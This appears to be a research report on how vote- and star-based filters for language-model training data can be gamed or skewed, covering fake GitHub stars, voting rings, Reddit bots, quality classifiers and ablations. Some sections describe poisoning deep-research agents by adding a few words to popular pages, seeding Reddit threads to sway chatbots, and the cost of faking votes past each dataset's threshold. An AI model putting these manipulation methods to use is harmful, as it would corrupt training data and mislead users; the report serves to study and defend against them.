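Hasabnis, who helped build ControlFlag, tested its rule that repositories with at least 100 stars are good. Hasabnis randomly chose 500 C++ repositories that met the rule. A ranking tool called GitRank scored them on code quality, maintenance and popularity, and split them into a better and a worse half. Hasabnis then compared both halves with 250 repositories that had fewer than 100 stars. The figures below are the average number of problems per thousand lines of code, calculated from the published totals.

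| 250 repositories each | Style errors | Security errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 stars, better half by GitRank | 21.7 | 0.24 |
| At least 100 stars, worse half by GitRank | 47.8 | 1.08 |
| Fewer than 100 stars | 38.0 | 0.68 |

The worse half of the starred repositories had more errors of both kinds than the repositories with few stars. Together, the two starred halves had 34.7 style errors and 0.66 security errors, compared with 38.0 and 0.68 for the repositories with few stars. Repositories that passed the 100-star threshold therefore had slightly tidier code and practically the same number of security errors. GitRank used these errors in its ranking, so some gap between the two halves is inevitable, but the gap still shows how much quality varies among projects that pass the same threshold.

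Hasabnis also trained ControlFlag on code from the different groups, and compared the better half of the starred repositories with those below 100 stars. There was no clear winner, even though leaving out the worse half gave stars an advantage. The trained systems were then tested on an unrelated project. At ControlFlag's more detailed level of analysis, the repositories with few stars covered the project better, with 591 of its code patterns missing from their data against 640 from the starred data. At the more abstract level the starred data did better, with none missing against three. Even the better half of the starred repositories contained pointless code, such as a condition that can never be true.

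This preliminary study covered one language and used a single project as the test. ControlFlag only counts patterns, so the result may not carry over to language models trained on starred code. The security and style errors also come from automatic checks, which don't measure whether a program does what its users need. Hasabnis didn't report how well the groups tested their code or how actively they maintained it, so the study doesn't show whether stars track either. Stars may not track maintenance, because users have little reason to withdraw a star when developers abandon a project. Attackers can also manipulate stars, and Hasabnis warns that they could damage ControlFlag by adding stars to a bad repository.

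### Faults that voters catch and faults they miss

Programmers do seem to notice when code fails to solve the problem, though the evidence is indirect. Chen and colleagues looked at the most frequently posted snippets. The largest group of secure code had 65 copies, all answering questions about logging in to Facebook from an Android app. Most of them couldn't solve the asker's problem, and askers accepted 28 percent. The largest insecure group had 32 copies of code that disables certificate checks, and askers accepted 41 percent. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people approve of whatever makes the error go away. Only one of the 32 answers warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and six others had a comment about the danger.

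Voters are much less likely to catch a fault that has no visible effect when they try the code. Examples include an unclosed file, which does harm only in a long-running program, a function that a later version will remove, and many security faults, which can come down to a few characters. A user with 27,700 reputation points posted two nearly identical answers, one that encrypts data in CFB mode and one that uses ECB mode. ECB is insecure because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of output, but the user mentioned no problem with it. Both snippets run and their results look equally scrambled, so readers who only ran them would have no reason to prefer either. Chen and colleagues suggest automatic tools that check such settings, which would catch this fault at once.

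## How are votes, karma and stars faked?

Researchers gave random posts an extra upvote to see how later voters would react, but other people add votes for profit. These bought votes usually reflect nobody's opinion of the post, whereas a voter who follows the crowd has at least seen it.

The simplest method is to pay a seller, who upvotes a post or stars a repository from many accounts. Members of a voting ring upvote one another's posts. Karma farming takes longer. Somebody builds up an account's standing with easy posts that many people will like, then sells or uses the account once its history looks trustworthy. Software can run the accounts in all these cases, and with a language model it can write convincing posts too. GitHub's rules forbid such fakery, and Reddit's content policy bans "content manipulation".

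### How StarScout finds fake stars

GitHub's public records show which account starred which repository and when. He, Kapravelos and colleagues used these records to build StarScout, a tool for detecting fake stars (*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, 2024). They ran it on all 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024.

StarScout looks for two patterns that sellers find hard to avoid. Some sellers use throwaway accounts, so it looks for accounts that starred a single repository and did at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Others reuse their accounts, which then have to star many customers' repositories within the promised delivery times. StarScout also looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Facebook has used the same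 algorithm to find fake likes. The throwaway pattern accounted for 1.06 million suspected fake stars and the group pattern for 4.93 million.

Not every repository with fake stars had paid for them. Many famous projects had a few, probably because sellers' accounts star them to look normal. The researchers therefore kept a repository only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fake stars also had to make up over 10 percent of its total. This left 18,617 of the 26,254 repositories, with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts. The six million in the paper's title is the number of suspected fake stars before this filtering.

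Campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. The 3.81 million stars are about 1.2 percent of all stars in the period, but they went to repositories that had few others. In July 2024, the worst month, StarScout flagged 3,499 repositories, one in six of those that received at least 50 stars that month.

### How often StarScout is wrong

Nobody has a complete list of fake stars to check StarScout against, so He and colleagues used an earlier report on a malware campaign, which listed 847 repositories and 15,672 accounts. StarScout had found 81 percent of the repositories and 76 percent of the accounts. It may do worse on more careful sellers, and it ignores any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, although one seller offered batches of 20.

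To estimate false alarms, the researchers checked which repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90 percent of the flagged repositories were gone, compared with 5 percent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57 percent and 3.5 percent.

These rates allow a rough estimate of the tool's precision. If wrongly flagged repositories disappeared at the ordinary rate of 5 percent, at least about 90 percent of the flagged repositories must have been flagged correctly to produce the observed rate. The share would be higher if some of the correctly flagged ones survived. The same calculation gives at least 55 percent for accounts, so the evidence against individual accounts is much weaker. Both estimates could be too high if wrongly flagged repositories or accounts disappeared more often than usual, for example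 if StarScout wrongly flagged repositories of pirated software that GitHub then deleted over copyright. Hao He and colleagues point out that even a tool that was right 99 percent of the time would have falsely accused about 180 repositories.

### What the fake stars promoted

Of the flagged repositories, 84 percent were active for less than ten days. The researchers could not read the deleted ones, but common words in their names, such as "crack", "bot" and "cheat", suggest pirated software, cryptocurrency tools and game cheats. Some similar repositories were still online and contained malware, so the researchers infer that most of the deleted ones were also traps for people looking for free software. One malicious repository's description suggested a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. It had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and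 would have met the Pile's requirement of more than 100.

The researchers also sorted 580 of the 1,783 surviving repositories by subject. Spam and phishing made up 22.6 percent. The largest group that looked legitimate was AI and language models, at 16.6 percent, and many of these repositories belonged to academic papers or startups. Blockchain projects followed with 13.1 percent. Startups have a motive to buy stars because some investors treat them as a sign of a product's prospects, and programmers may buy them to impress employers.

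Fake stars did little to attract real ones. A repository with 1 percent more fake stars in one month got about 0.07 percent more real stars in the next month and 0.03 percent more in the month after. A 1 percent increase in real stars went with gains of 0.36 and 0.15 percent over the same two months. From the third month on, each extra 1 percent of accumulated fake stars went with about 0.04 percent fewer new real stars. The researchers conclude that fake stars help for less than two months and then become a liability. They can't be sure that the fake stars cause the later decline, because an inexperienced owner might both buy stars and fail to build something people want.

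Fake stars count toward a repository's total until GitHub removes them, so a dataset builder who counts total stars won't notice that real interest has faded. One phishing repository had lost almost all its fake stars, but another still had 175 of 197 after a year. The second looked like a machine learning project for six months before its owner added the malware link, so anyone who checked it early would have found nothing wrong.

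The conference version of the study appeared in 2026, but its data still end in December 2024, so they don't show whether the surge continued after that. The researchers reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and all were gone by August 2025.

### Voting rings on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow does not publish who voted for what, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of fraud. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, searched the sites where users discuss how the network should run for "voting ring", and read a random sample of 1,697 of the results. Only 74 described a method of fraud, most often a voting ring. Others described users who downvoted somebody out of revenge, or who rewarded a friend with a bounty, which is reputation that an asker offers for a good answer.

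In one case, users suspected students from a single university of creating dozens of accounts. The accounts posted bad questions, answered them with mostly plagiarized text and voted for one another. Members of a ring can earn the 15 reputation points they need to upvote by accepting each other's answers. In another case, a moderator who deleted an account wrote that its ring had been "propping up low-quality or incorrect content".

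The researchers then wrote two detection algorithms. One searched a network of 21,072 users who had answered each other's questions for isolated groups that replied unusually fast, accepted all of one another's answers or posted near-copies. The other looked for sudden jumps in a user's reputation. Stack Overflow had already removed reputation from around 60 to 80 percent of the users the algorithms flagged. The rest may be innocent, or the site may have missed them. It had often penalized only one or two members of a suspicious group.

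This evidence suggests that a later copy of Stack Overflow's data is cleaner than an early one, because the site cancels votes and removes posts when it catches a voting ring. The evidence doesn't show what share of the site's votes are fake.

### Fake votes and automated accounts on Reddit

The consulting firm Thinkst tested how easily fake accounts could influence Reddit. According to Vice, its researchers ran about 50 accounts on r/netsec, a computer security forum that then had about 130,000 subscribers, and easily got posts onto its front page. The moderators identified only 20 of the 50 accounts. The researchers had less success on r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million subscribers and far more voting, but they could still push a post's score down from 70 to 30.

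Reddit has long tried to make such tests harder. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports that the site used to "fuzz" the upvote and downvote totals it displayed to combat spam, while keeping the score exact. In July 2014 it replaced the totals with a points system that was only "semi-accurate". If dataset builders collected scores blurred in this way, some posts close to a threshold of 3 will be on the wrong side of it.

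In June 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the company was cancelling nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day and blocking up to 23 million views of spam, according to PPC Land (2026). Global Dating Insights reports that the first figure covers votes on posts over the previous three months. Reddit counted about 2.2 billion new posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or 12 million a day. That is about one cancelled vote for every six new posts or comments, though the two figures come from different periods. The company did not say how many votes it receives in total or how many fake ones it misses.

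In its post on the same half-year, Reddit also reported that moderators, administrators or the posters themselves had taken down about 154 million posts and comments, some 7 percent of the total. Dataset builders who leave out removed content, as Dolma's did, benefit from this work. In the first half of 2024, Reddit classed 66.5 percent of its administrators' removals as spam and only 1.8 percent as other cases, such as manipulation that wasn't spam. These percentages don't show how common fake votes are, because cancelling a fake vote doesn't remove the post that received it.

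Reddit announced new controls on automated accounts in March 2026. It labels permitted bots and may ask an account that behaves like a bot to confirm that a person is behind it. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that the company also removes around 100,000 accounts a day. But Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* reports that Reddit does not check all its users, and that it lets people write posts with AI unless a subreddit's moderators forbid it. So even if the controls work, they will not keep AI-written text out of training data.

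Bots can be hard to spot, as University of Zurich researchers showed when they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview to study persuasion. Moderators used to check an account's earlier posts, but Reddit now lets users hide them. Moderators told PPC Land in 2025 that networks of bots were hiding their posts to avoid detection.

### Threads written for chatbots

Companies have also begun to write Reddit posts to influence chatbots' answers, a practice known as answer engine optimization. In 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said sellers of these products were posting to influence chatbots (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each have a deal to use Reddit's content,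 according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs quotes a moderator who described how companies plant product mentions in Reddit threads. Somebody asks a vague question on which many people have opinions, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Real users reply, and the company's accounts mention its product among the replies. These accounts look like ordinary users because of histories built through karma farming, and some belong to real people who accepted payment. Karma farmers choose posts for their appeal, and the votes on them are often real, so a score filter would accept these posts even if it could exclude every fake vote.

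Seeded threads can influence a chatbot without entering its training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested AI systems that write reports from web searches and found that they repeatedly relied on the same few user-written pages. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could get the planted text cited in 38 to 51 percent of the reports on a topic. The attack needs no votes if the page is already popular. The study is weak evidence about training, where a planted sentence is one among billions. Seeded threads could matter more there if companies post the same claim in many places.

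Search Engine Journal's *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* predicts that platforms will learn to filter out seeded threads, much as Google learned to ignore links bought to improve search rankings. Reddit says its users saw 20 percent less spam than a year earlier, which is some evidence of this. But Reddit can only count the spam it recognizes, and seeded threads are designed to look like ordinary conversation.

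### How many fake votes it takes to pass a threshold

A new Reddit post starts with a score of 1, because Reddit counts the author's own upvote. Each account can vote once on a post, so two other accounts can raise it to 3, WebText's threshold. At least half of the posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment ended with a score of 2 or less, so many need just one or two more votes. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes advertised at 2 cents each, so two would cost 4 cents, though the seller may not deliver or may demand a larger order.

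OpenWebText2's rule is even easier to satisfy because it adds up a link's scores across posts. A spammer who posts a link three times passes without any extra votes.

| Rule | Fewest fake reactions needed | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2, total of at least 3 | None | Three posts with the same link |
| WebText, at least 3 karma | 2 upvotes | Nothing |
| Dolma, Reddit comments, at least 3 | 2 upvotes | A comment of at least 500 characters |
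| Pile, Stack Exchange, at least 3 upvotes | 3 upvotes | A place among the top three answers |
| LIMA, Stack Exchange, at least 10 | 10 upvotes | The top answer to one of the site's highest-scoring questions |
| Pile, GitHub, more than 100 stars | 101 stars | About $10 at the cheapest price He and colleagues found in 2024 |

The low thresholds are useful because they exclude junk that nobody votes for, but spammers can get past them by voting for their own junk. In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 pages were junk, and removing all of it raised average correctness by 0.8. If fake votes get a quarter of the junk past the threshold, the average rises by only 0.51.

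Faking a place among the most upvoted posts takes far more accounts. Reaching a score of 2,000 with fake votes alone would take 1,999 accounts besides the author's, and Reddit would have many chances to notice them. The advertised price would still be only about $40, so the main obstacle is avoiding detection. Faking popularity is much easier in a small forum, where 50 accounts were enough for Thinkst to reach the front page. GitHub's list of trending projects seems fairly resistant to fake stars, since only 78 of the 18,617 flagged repositories ever appeared on it.

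A strict cut-off takes more fake votes to pass, but it isn't necessarily safer, because it also keeps fewer honest posts. Suppose every post starts with a score of 1, and a site has 100,000 honest posts, of which 33,000 reach a score of 3 and 1,000 reach 500. Spammers with 10,000 fake votes could use two votes per post to get 5,000 posts over the low threshold, 13 percent of the posts that pass. At 499 votes per post, they could get only 20 over the high threshold, 2 percent of those that pass, so the strict cut-off is safer in this case.

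However, fake votes can attract real ones by making a post more visible. If each fake vote brought in about six and a half real votes, the spammers would need only 66 fake votes per post and could get about 150 posts over the high threshold. The two datasets would then be equally polluted, and with a stronger effect the strict one would be worse. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, a single early upvote added 11 percent, which is 6.6 votes for a post that would otherwise have reached 60. Later fake votes probably attract fewer, so a strict cut-off is likely to remain safer than a low one on a large forum, but this is much less certain on a small forum.

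### Data from before 2018 and data collected now

WebText, whose links date from December 2017 or earlier, predates most but not all of these problems. Stack Overflow's users were already complaining about voting rings, and He and colleagues cite a study that found 63,872 accounts suspected of selling GitHub stars between 2015 and 2019. But people then faked votes to influence human readers or win reputation, not to influence chatbots. Language models could not yet write convincing posts, so spam had to be written by people or put together from templates, which probably made it easier to recognize.

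The data for the Pile, which EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, also predate the rise in fake stars. Someone who collected GitHub repositories the same way in July 2024 would have found many more fake-star campaigns among the newly popular ones. Waiting a few months would have helped, because GitHub deletes most of the malware, but it would have helped less with startups and paper authors who had bought stars for working code. That code may be good, but bought stars aren't evidence of its quality.

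A recent Reddit thread about a product is riskier than one from 2017, particularly in fields such as supplements where sellers are active. The date of the copy also matters, because an old page downloaded today may contain text that somebody added last month, and somebody may have bought stars for an old repository last year. To avoid this, a dataset builder needs a copy made at the time, with the scores it had then. For programming, though, the answers in an old copy may describe software that has since changed.

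## What does a quality classifier learn from upvoted text?

Most web pages never appear in a Reddit post, and nobody can upvote a museum's website or a local newspaper's archive. A quality classifier like the Pile's lets a dataset builder use votes to choose among these pages too.

### From upvoted text to the whole web

The builder first collects positive examples, which are documents assumed to be good, such as pages that passed a vote threshold. The negative examples are usually a similar amount of text drawn at random from the web. Nobody checks whether the negatives are bad, and some are surely excellent. The builder then trains a small program to tell the two groups apart by their words, runs it on every page in a web collection, and keeps the pages with high scores.

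A score therefore measures how much more typical a page is of the positive examples than of the web in general. For a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of both, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of a page as

s = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) is how common such a page is among the positive examples, and p(web) is how common it is on the web. Suppose election reports make up 4 percent of the positive examples and 1 percent of the web. They score 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If recipes make up 1 percent of both, they score 0.5, however good the recipes are. Poems that make up 0.1 percent of the positive examples and 1 percent of the web score 0.09. The formula has no term for whether a page is true.

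### GPT-3's sampling rule

The best-known early example is the quality classifier OpenAI trained for GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI used WebText (pages from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma), Wikipedia and a collection of books as positive examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative examples. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word on the page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

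They did not simply keep every page above a fixed score. For each page, a computer drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with a parameter of 9, and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − s. The NumPy function they used draws numbers from zero upwards, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Replacing x with 1 − s gives

chance of keeping a page = (2 − s)⁻⁹

(The textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1 instead of 0. Under that version the rule would keep every page.)

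The Pile's builders used the same rule with a parameter of 3, which they chose to get the amount of text they needed.

| Score of the page | Chance of being kept, GPT-3 | Chance of being kept, the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

GPT-3's rule discards many high-scoring pages and nearly all low-scoring ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pages score 0.9 and the other 900 score 0.1. The rule keeps about 42 of the high-scoring pages and 3 of the low-scoring ones, so the share of high scorers rises from 10 percent to 94 percent. The developers wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike the positive examples, and they chose the rule's parameter to match the scores their classifier gave WebText. On the Pile's sample of Common Crawl, Gao and colleagues kept 23.9 percent of the pages with a parameter of 3, and calculated that GPT-3's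 parameter of 9 would have kept 6.0 percent.

OpenAI also removed near-copies of WebText's pages from the filtered collection, so the classifier mostly contributed pages to GPT-3 that had not qualified for WebText. The classifier selected these pages partly for their resemblance to upvoted pages, but Reddit's votes were only one of three influences on it. The Pile's filter depended more on votes because its builders used only OpenWebText2 as positive examples. They also tried using the entire Pile, which made little difference to the scores.

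### Similar wording, opposite claims

These classifiers are simple because they have to process billions of pages. GPT-3's classifier used word counts. FastText, the software behind the Pile's classifier, uses words and pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose a 500-word article explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses. Deleting the word "not" from its main claim would make the article wrong but hardly change its score, because all its other words and nearly all its word pairs would stay the same.

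Correctness can affect the score only if true pages differ from false ones in their wording. Advertisements for miracle cures, for example, have a recognizable vocabulary, and a classifier trained on Wikipedia will probably reject many of them. But it can accept a false claim written in the style of a news report, and it may reject a correct answer full of slang and spelling mistakes.

If some upvoted answers are wrong but look like the correct ones, the classifier therefore learns almost the same thing as it would have from correct answers alone. It does not learn the false claims, but it also cannot reject them on other pages. A few fake votes among a hundred thousand positive examples will barely change the scores, but a spammer can pass the filter by copying the style of upvoted text.

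*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tests whether writing style affects the scores of a classifier for educational text. Rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style raised its score, which could get the page into the training data. That classifier was trained on labels from a language model rather than votes, but a classifier that uses words and word pairs is likely to be at least as sensitive to style.

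A classifier can also learn a difference between its positive and negative examples that has nothing to do with quality. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a set of AI-generated answers to instructions, as positive examples. These texts were shorter than typical web pages, and the resulting classifier gave shorter pages higher scores. Using only the longer OpenOrca texts didn't fix the problem, but matching the length of the negative examples to OpenOrca's did. GPT-3's filter instead favors longer texts, at least in school newspapers, where an opinion piece twice as long as another scored 9 percentage points higher, other things being equal.

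### Which school newspapers the filter favoured

That figure comes from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), for which Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter because OpenAI had not released it. Their positive examples were equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. The classifier told this text from Common Crawl with 91.7 percent accuracy. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. These articles have similar purposes and authors of similar age, but come from very different places.

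Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher (on a scale of 100) than pieces about food, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

The positive examples may explain some of this. The researchers found that the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* were the largest sources in OpenWebText, and that 1 percent of its 311,000 websites supplied 75 percent of its documents. Links to such sites do well in busy subreddits such as r/politics and r/worldnews. When Reddit users upvote political news, a classifier trained on their links will give higher scores to a student's article about an election than to one about the school cafeteria. But the experiment can't separate the influence of Reddit users from that of Wikipedia and the books.

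The researchers also compared average scores across 968 schools. Newspapers scored higher if the school was larger, public, or in an area with more urban residents, more college graduates or more expensive homes. Each effect was small. Scores were about one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the urban share of the population was 14 percentage points higher.

The effects add up, however. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county and another is in an entirely rural one. The urban school has four times as many students, nearby homes are worth four times as much, and 60 percent of local adults have a degree, compared with 20 percent near the rural school. The regression predicts that the urban school's articles will score about 12 points higher. Under GPT-3's rule, an increase in score from 0.30 to 0.42 raises an article's chance of being kept from 0.8 to 1.6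 percent, so the urban school's articles would be about twice as likely to enter the training data.

All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores between schools, so the filter is far from simply sorting by wealth. The finding also comes from a sample that is neither random nor representative, because it covers schools that used one website template. Gururangan and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of writing, such as social media posts.

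### Scores and reliable news

Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considers highly factual and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings (p = 0.085). If a high score indicated correctness, the articles from reliable outlets should have scored higher.

The sample is large, so its size is unlikely to explain the non-significant result. The test measures the biggest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below any given score. If it covered all the articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about 2 percentage points. A filter using these scores would then let through almost equal shares of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets, whatever the cut-off. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and even an unreliable outlet publishes many true articles, so the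 test could miss a weak relation between score and truth. But a filter that tracked truth well would probably show a larger gap.

The researchers also compared the filter's scores with two other standards of quality, examiners' marks and Pulitzer Prizes. Across 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the correlation between the scores and the marks was only 0.12. The essay question affected the score far more, and essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored much higher than essays on any other question, whatever their marks. Pulitzer-winning books of poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. These tests provide little evidence about correctness, but they make it clearer that the score mostly reflects subject and genre.

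Audits of other filters have found similar problems. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined how 16 filters, including a reconstruction of the Pile's, treat African American Language. It found that the dialect was better represented in the unfiltered part of C4, a large web dataset. C4's filters rely on rules and word lists, so that result isn't evidence against votes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested whether quality filters also remove harmful text. It found that most toxic content survived them and concluded that "quality is not a proxy of safety".

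### DataComp-LM's comparison of positive examples

Builders still use such filters because they work, at least on the usual tests. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison, training many models in the same way on different selections of web text. They wanted their classifier's positive examples to answer questions and follow instructions, so they took 100,000 from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-generated instructions and answers, and the rest, which should be another 100,000, from r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5).

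Each ELI5 example paired a question with its highest-karma answer. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer needed at least 5, and the thread needed at least three comments. If two answers tied, the longer one was used. The 200,000 negative examples came from web pages that had passed simple rules against spam.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages, then repeated this with other positive examples. In the table, CORE is an average over 22 tests on which random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing gives 25.

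| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as in GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The classifier trained on OpenWebText2, the only set in the table chosen entirely by votes, did worst on CORE. Filtering with it gave a worse model than using no classifier. Both models score no better than guessing on MMLU, so MMLU can't show which is better at this size.

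*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had tested a similar classifier, also with OpenWebText2 as positive examples, on 1.3-billion-parameter models. According to Gururangan and colleagues, it found that aggressive filtering made the models worse. Keeping only the top 10 percent is aggressive, so OpenWebText2 might have done better with a milder cut-off. For the OpenHermes and ELI5 mixture, by contrast, CORE rose as Li and colleagues filtered more strictly, from 38.7 when they kept the top 20 percent to 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 41.0 for the top 10 percent.

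The comparison doesn't establish that votes on answers work while votes on links don't, though this is plausible because people can vote on a link without reading the page. It tests ELI5 only together with OpenHermes, whose answers no Reddit user had voted on. The gain could come from the AI-generated half, the question-and-answer format, or the votes. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen ELI5 answers instead of the top ones would show what the votes add.

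Li and colleagues also tried PageRank as a popularity signal. Google built its search engine on this measure, which rates a website by how many other sites link to it and how prominent those sites are. When they kept only the top 20 percent by PageRank, a smaller model scored 26.1 on CORE, compared with 27.5 without the filter. They also divided the web into fifths by PageRank, and none did better than a random sample of the whole.

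### Models and datasets that reuse the classifier

Li and colleagues' dataset contains 3.2 billion documents, or about 16,000 for each positive example used to train their classifier. They published the classifier, so the preferences of ELI5's voters have also influenced other projects. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset whose builders ran this classifier alongside one of their own.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also used the classifier to pick high-quality web text for OLMo 2, a family of open language models. The cut-off was a score of about 0.033, which kept about 66 percent of the web text. A page could therefore pass even if the classifier rated it as far more like typical web text than like OpenHermes or ELI5. The filter evidently finds few pages that look like a good ELI5 answer and mostly removes those that look least like one.

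Newer projects have started to replace it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the OLMo team trained a new fastText classifier and sorted the pages on each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels. If a classifier scores political news highly, for example, sorting within topics keeps those scores from changing how much of the data is about politics. The classifier can still favor one style over another within a topic.

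Researchers still used the DataComp-LM classifier as a standard of comparison in 2026. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) says the classifier's positive examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, unlike the encyclopedias and books that earlier filters were trained to favor. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) claims that its own classifier makes training 1.35 times as efficient as DataComp-LM's does, measured by how well the models predict general web text.

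### What the benchmark gains can show

The best reply to Gururangan and colleagues is that a filter may be unfair to poetry and rural schools and still produce models that answer more questions correctly. MMLU questions have right answers, so a model that scores higher is correct more often, at least on those questions. With a better training setting, DataComp-LM's filter raised MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3 and CORE from 39.7 to 44.1. A later model with 7 billion parameters, trained mostly on the filtered pages, scored 64 percent on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much computation.

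The gains don't seem to come from exam questions that had leaked into the training data. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions and answers, the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. The filtered data also did well with two other model designs. Li and colleagues could not repeat their training runs often enough to measure random variation, so small differences in their tables deserve some caution.

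A filter can also favour a test in subtler ways. Nait Saada and colleagues trained classifiers on several sets of positive examples, and the one trained on questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, selected the pages that gave the best results on ARC-Easy. No set was best on every test, though the mixture of OpenHermes and ELI5 was a good choice overall. As filtering got stricter, the selected pages became more similar to the tests. A filter built from questions and answers may help partly because most tests have the same format. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that three tests, including MMLU, share more passages with FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered for educational text, than with the other web datasets it checked. The overlap was in the questions' source passages and did not give away answers.

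Nait Saada and colleagues also found that the gains don't come from making web data resemble the positive examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections and tested how well each model predicted the positive examples. Moderate filtering improved the predictions, but stricter filtering made them worse again, even while test scores kept rising. The one exception was the classifier trained on ARC-Easy. They attribute the pattern to the formula for the classifier's score, which gives higher scores to pages that are unlike the ordinary web as well as to pages that are like the positive examples. They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages.

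That partly fits the argument that a low vote threshold helps mostly by excluding junk. But both teams got better test scores by discarding far more than obvious junk, and DataComp-LM discarded nine pages out of ten. Nait Saada and colleagues also used models much smaller than current ones, so the best filtering strictness may be different for full-size models.

A filter that raises benchmark scores also doesn't necessarily keep the pages people consider better. Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge whether about 500 web pages belonged in a training set. The filter that agreed with them best was a language model asked to rate each page. Training on the pages it chose gave a CORE score of 28.5, while several fastText classifiers that agreed with the judges less led to scores above 31. The researchers suspect that people choose pages that are too similar.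 Another possibility is that the benchmarks miss some of what the judges valued.

These averages barely measure whether filtering by approved style makes a model repeat popular falsehoods. The full set of 53 tests in DataComp-LM includes one, with 219 questions, on telling common misconceptions from the truth. If a filter lowered a model's score on that test by 20 points, the average over all 53 would fall by less than 0.4 points.

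## Do models trained on popular data perform better?

The most direct way to test whether popular data produces better models is an ablation, which here means training two models in the same way, one on all the data and the other on only the popular part, and giving both the same tests. DataComp-LM varied the classifier, so it couldn't show what the votes themselves contributed. Two teams have run ablations of GitHub stars on code, where running a program shows whether it works.

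### Code from repositories with at least five stars

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) at BigCode, an open research collaboration, tested whether popular repositories contain better code. Like the Pile's builders, they measured popularity by stars. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript from GitHub, with near-duplicates and personal information already removed. They then trained an identical model on only the files from repositories with at least 5 stars, which made up 83 gigabytes, or 31 percent of the data. Even this low threshold removed most of the data, partly because more than 40 percent of the files came from repositories with no stars. Raising it to 10 would have removed only another 5 percent of the data.

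The models wrote short functions from descriptions in two standard problem sets, HumanEval and MBPP, and hidden test cases checked whether each function worked. The researchers used 200 attempts at each problem to estimate the chance that a single attempt would pass and the chance that at least one of 100 would (pass@100). In a separate test, a model saw a working function with one line missing and had to reproduce that line exactly.

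| Percentage solved, all code → code with 5 or more stars | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, one attempt | 10 → 8 | 12 → 8 | 12 → 10 |
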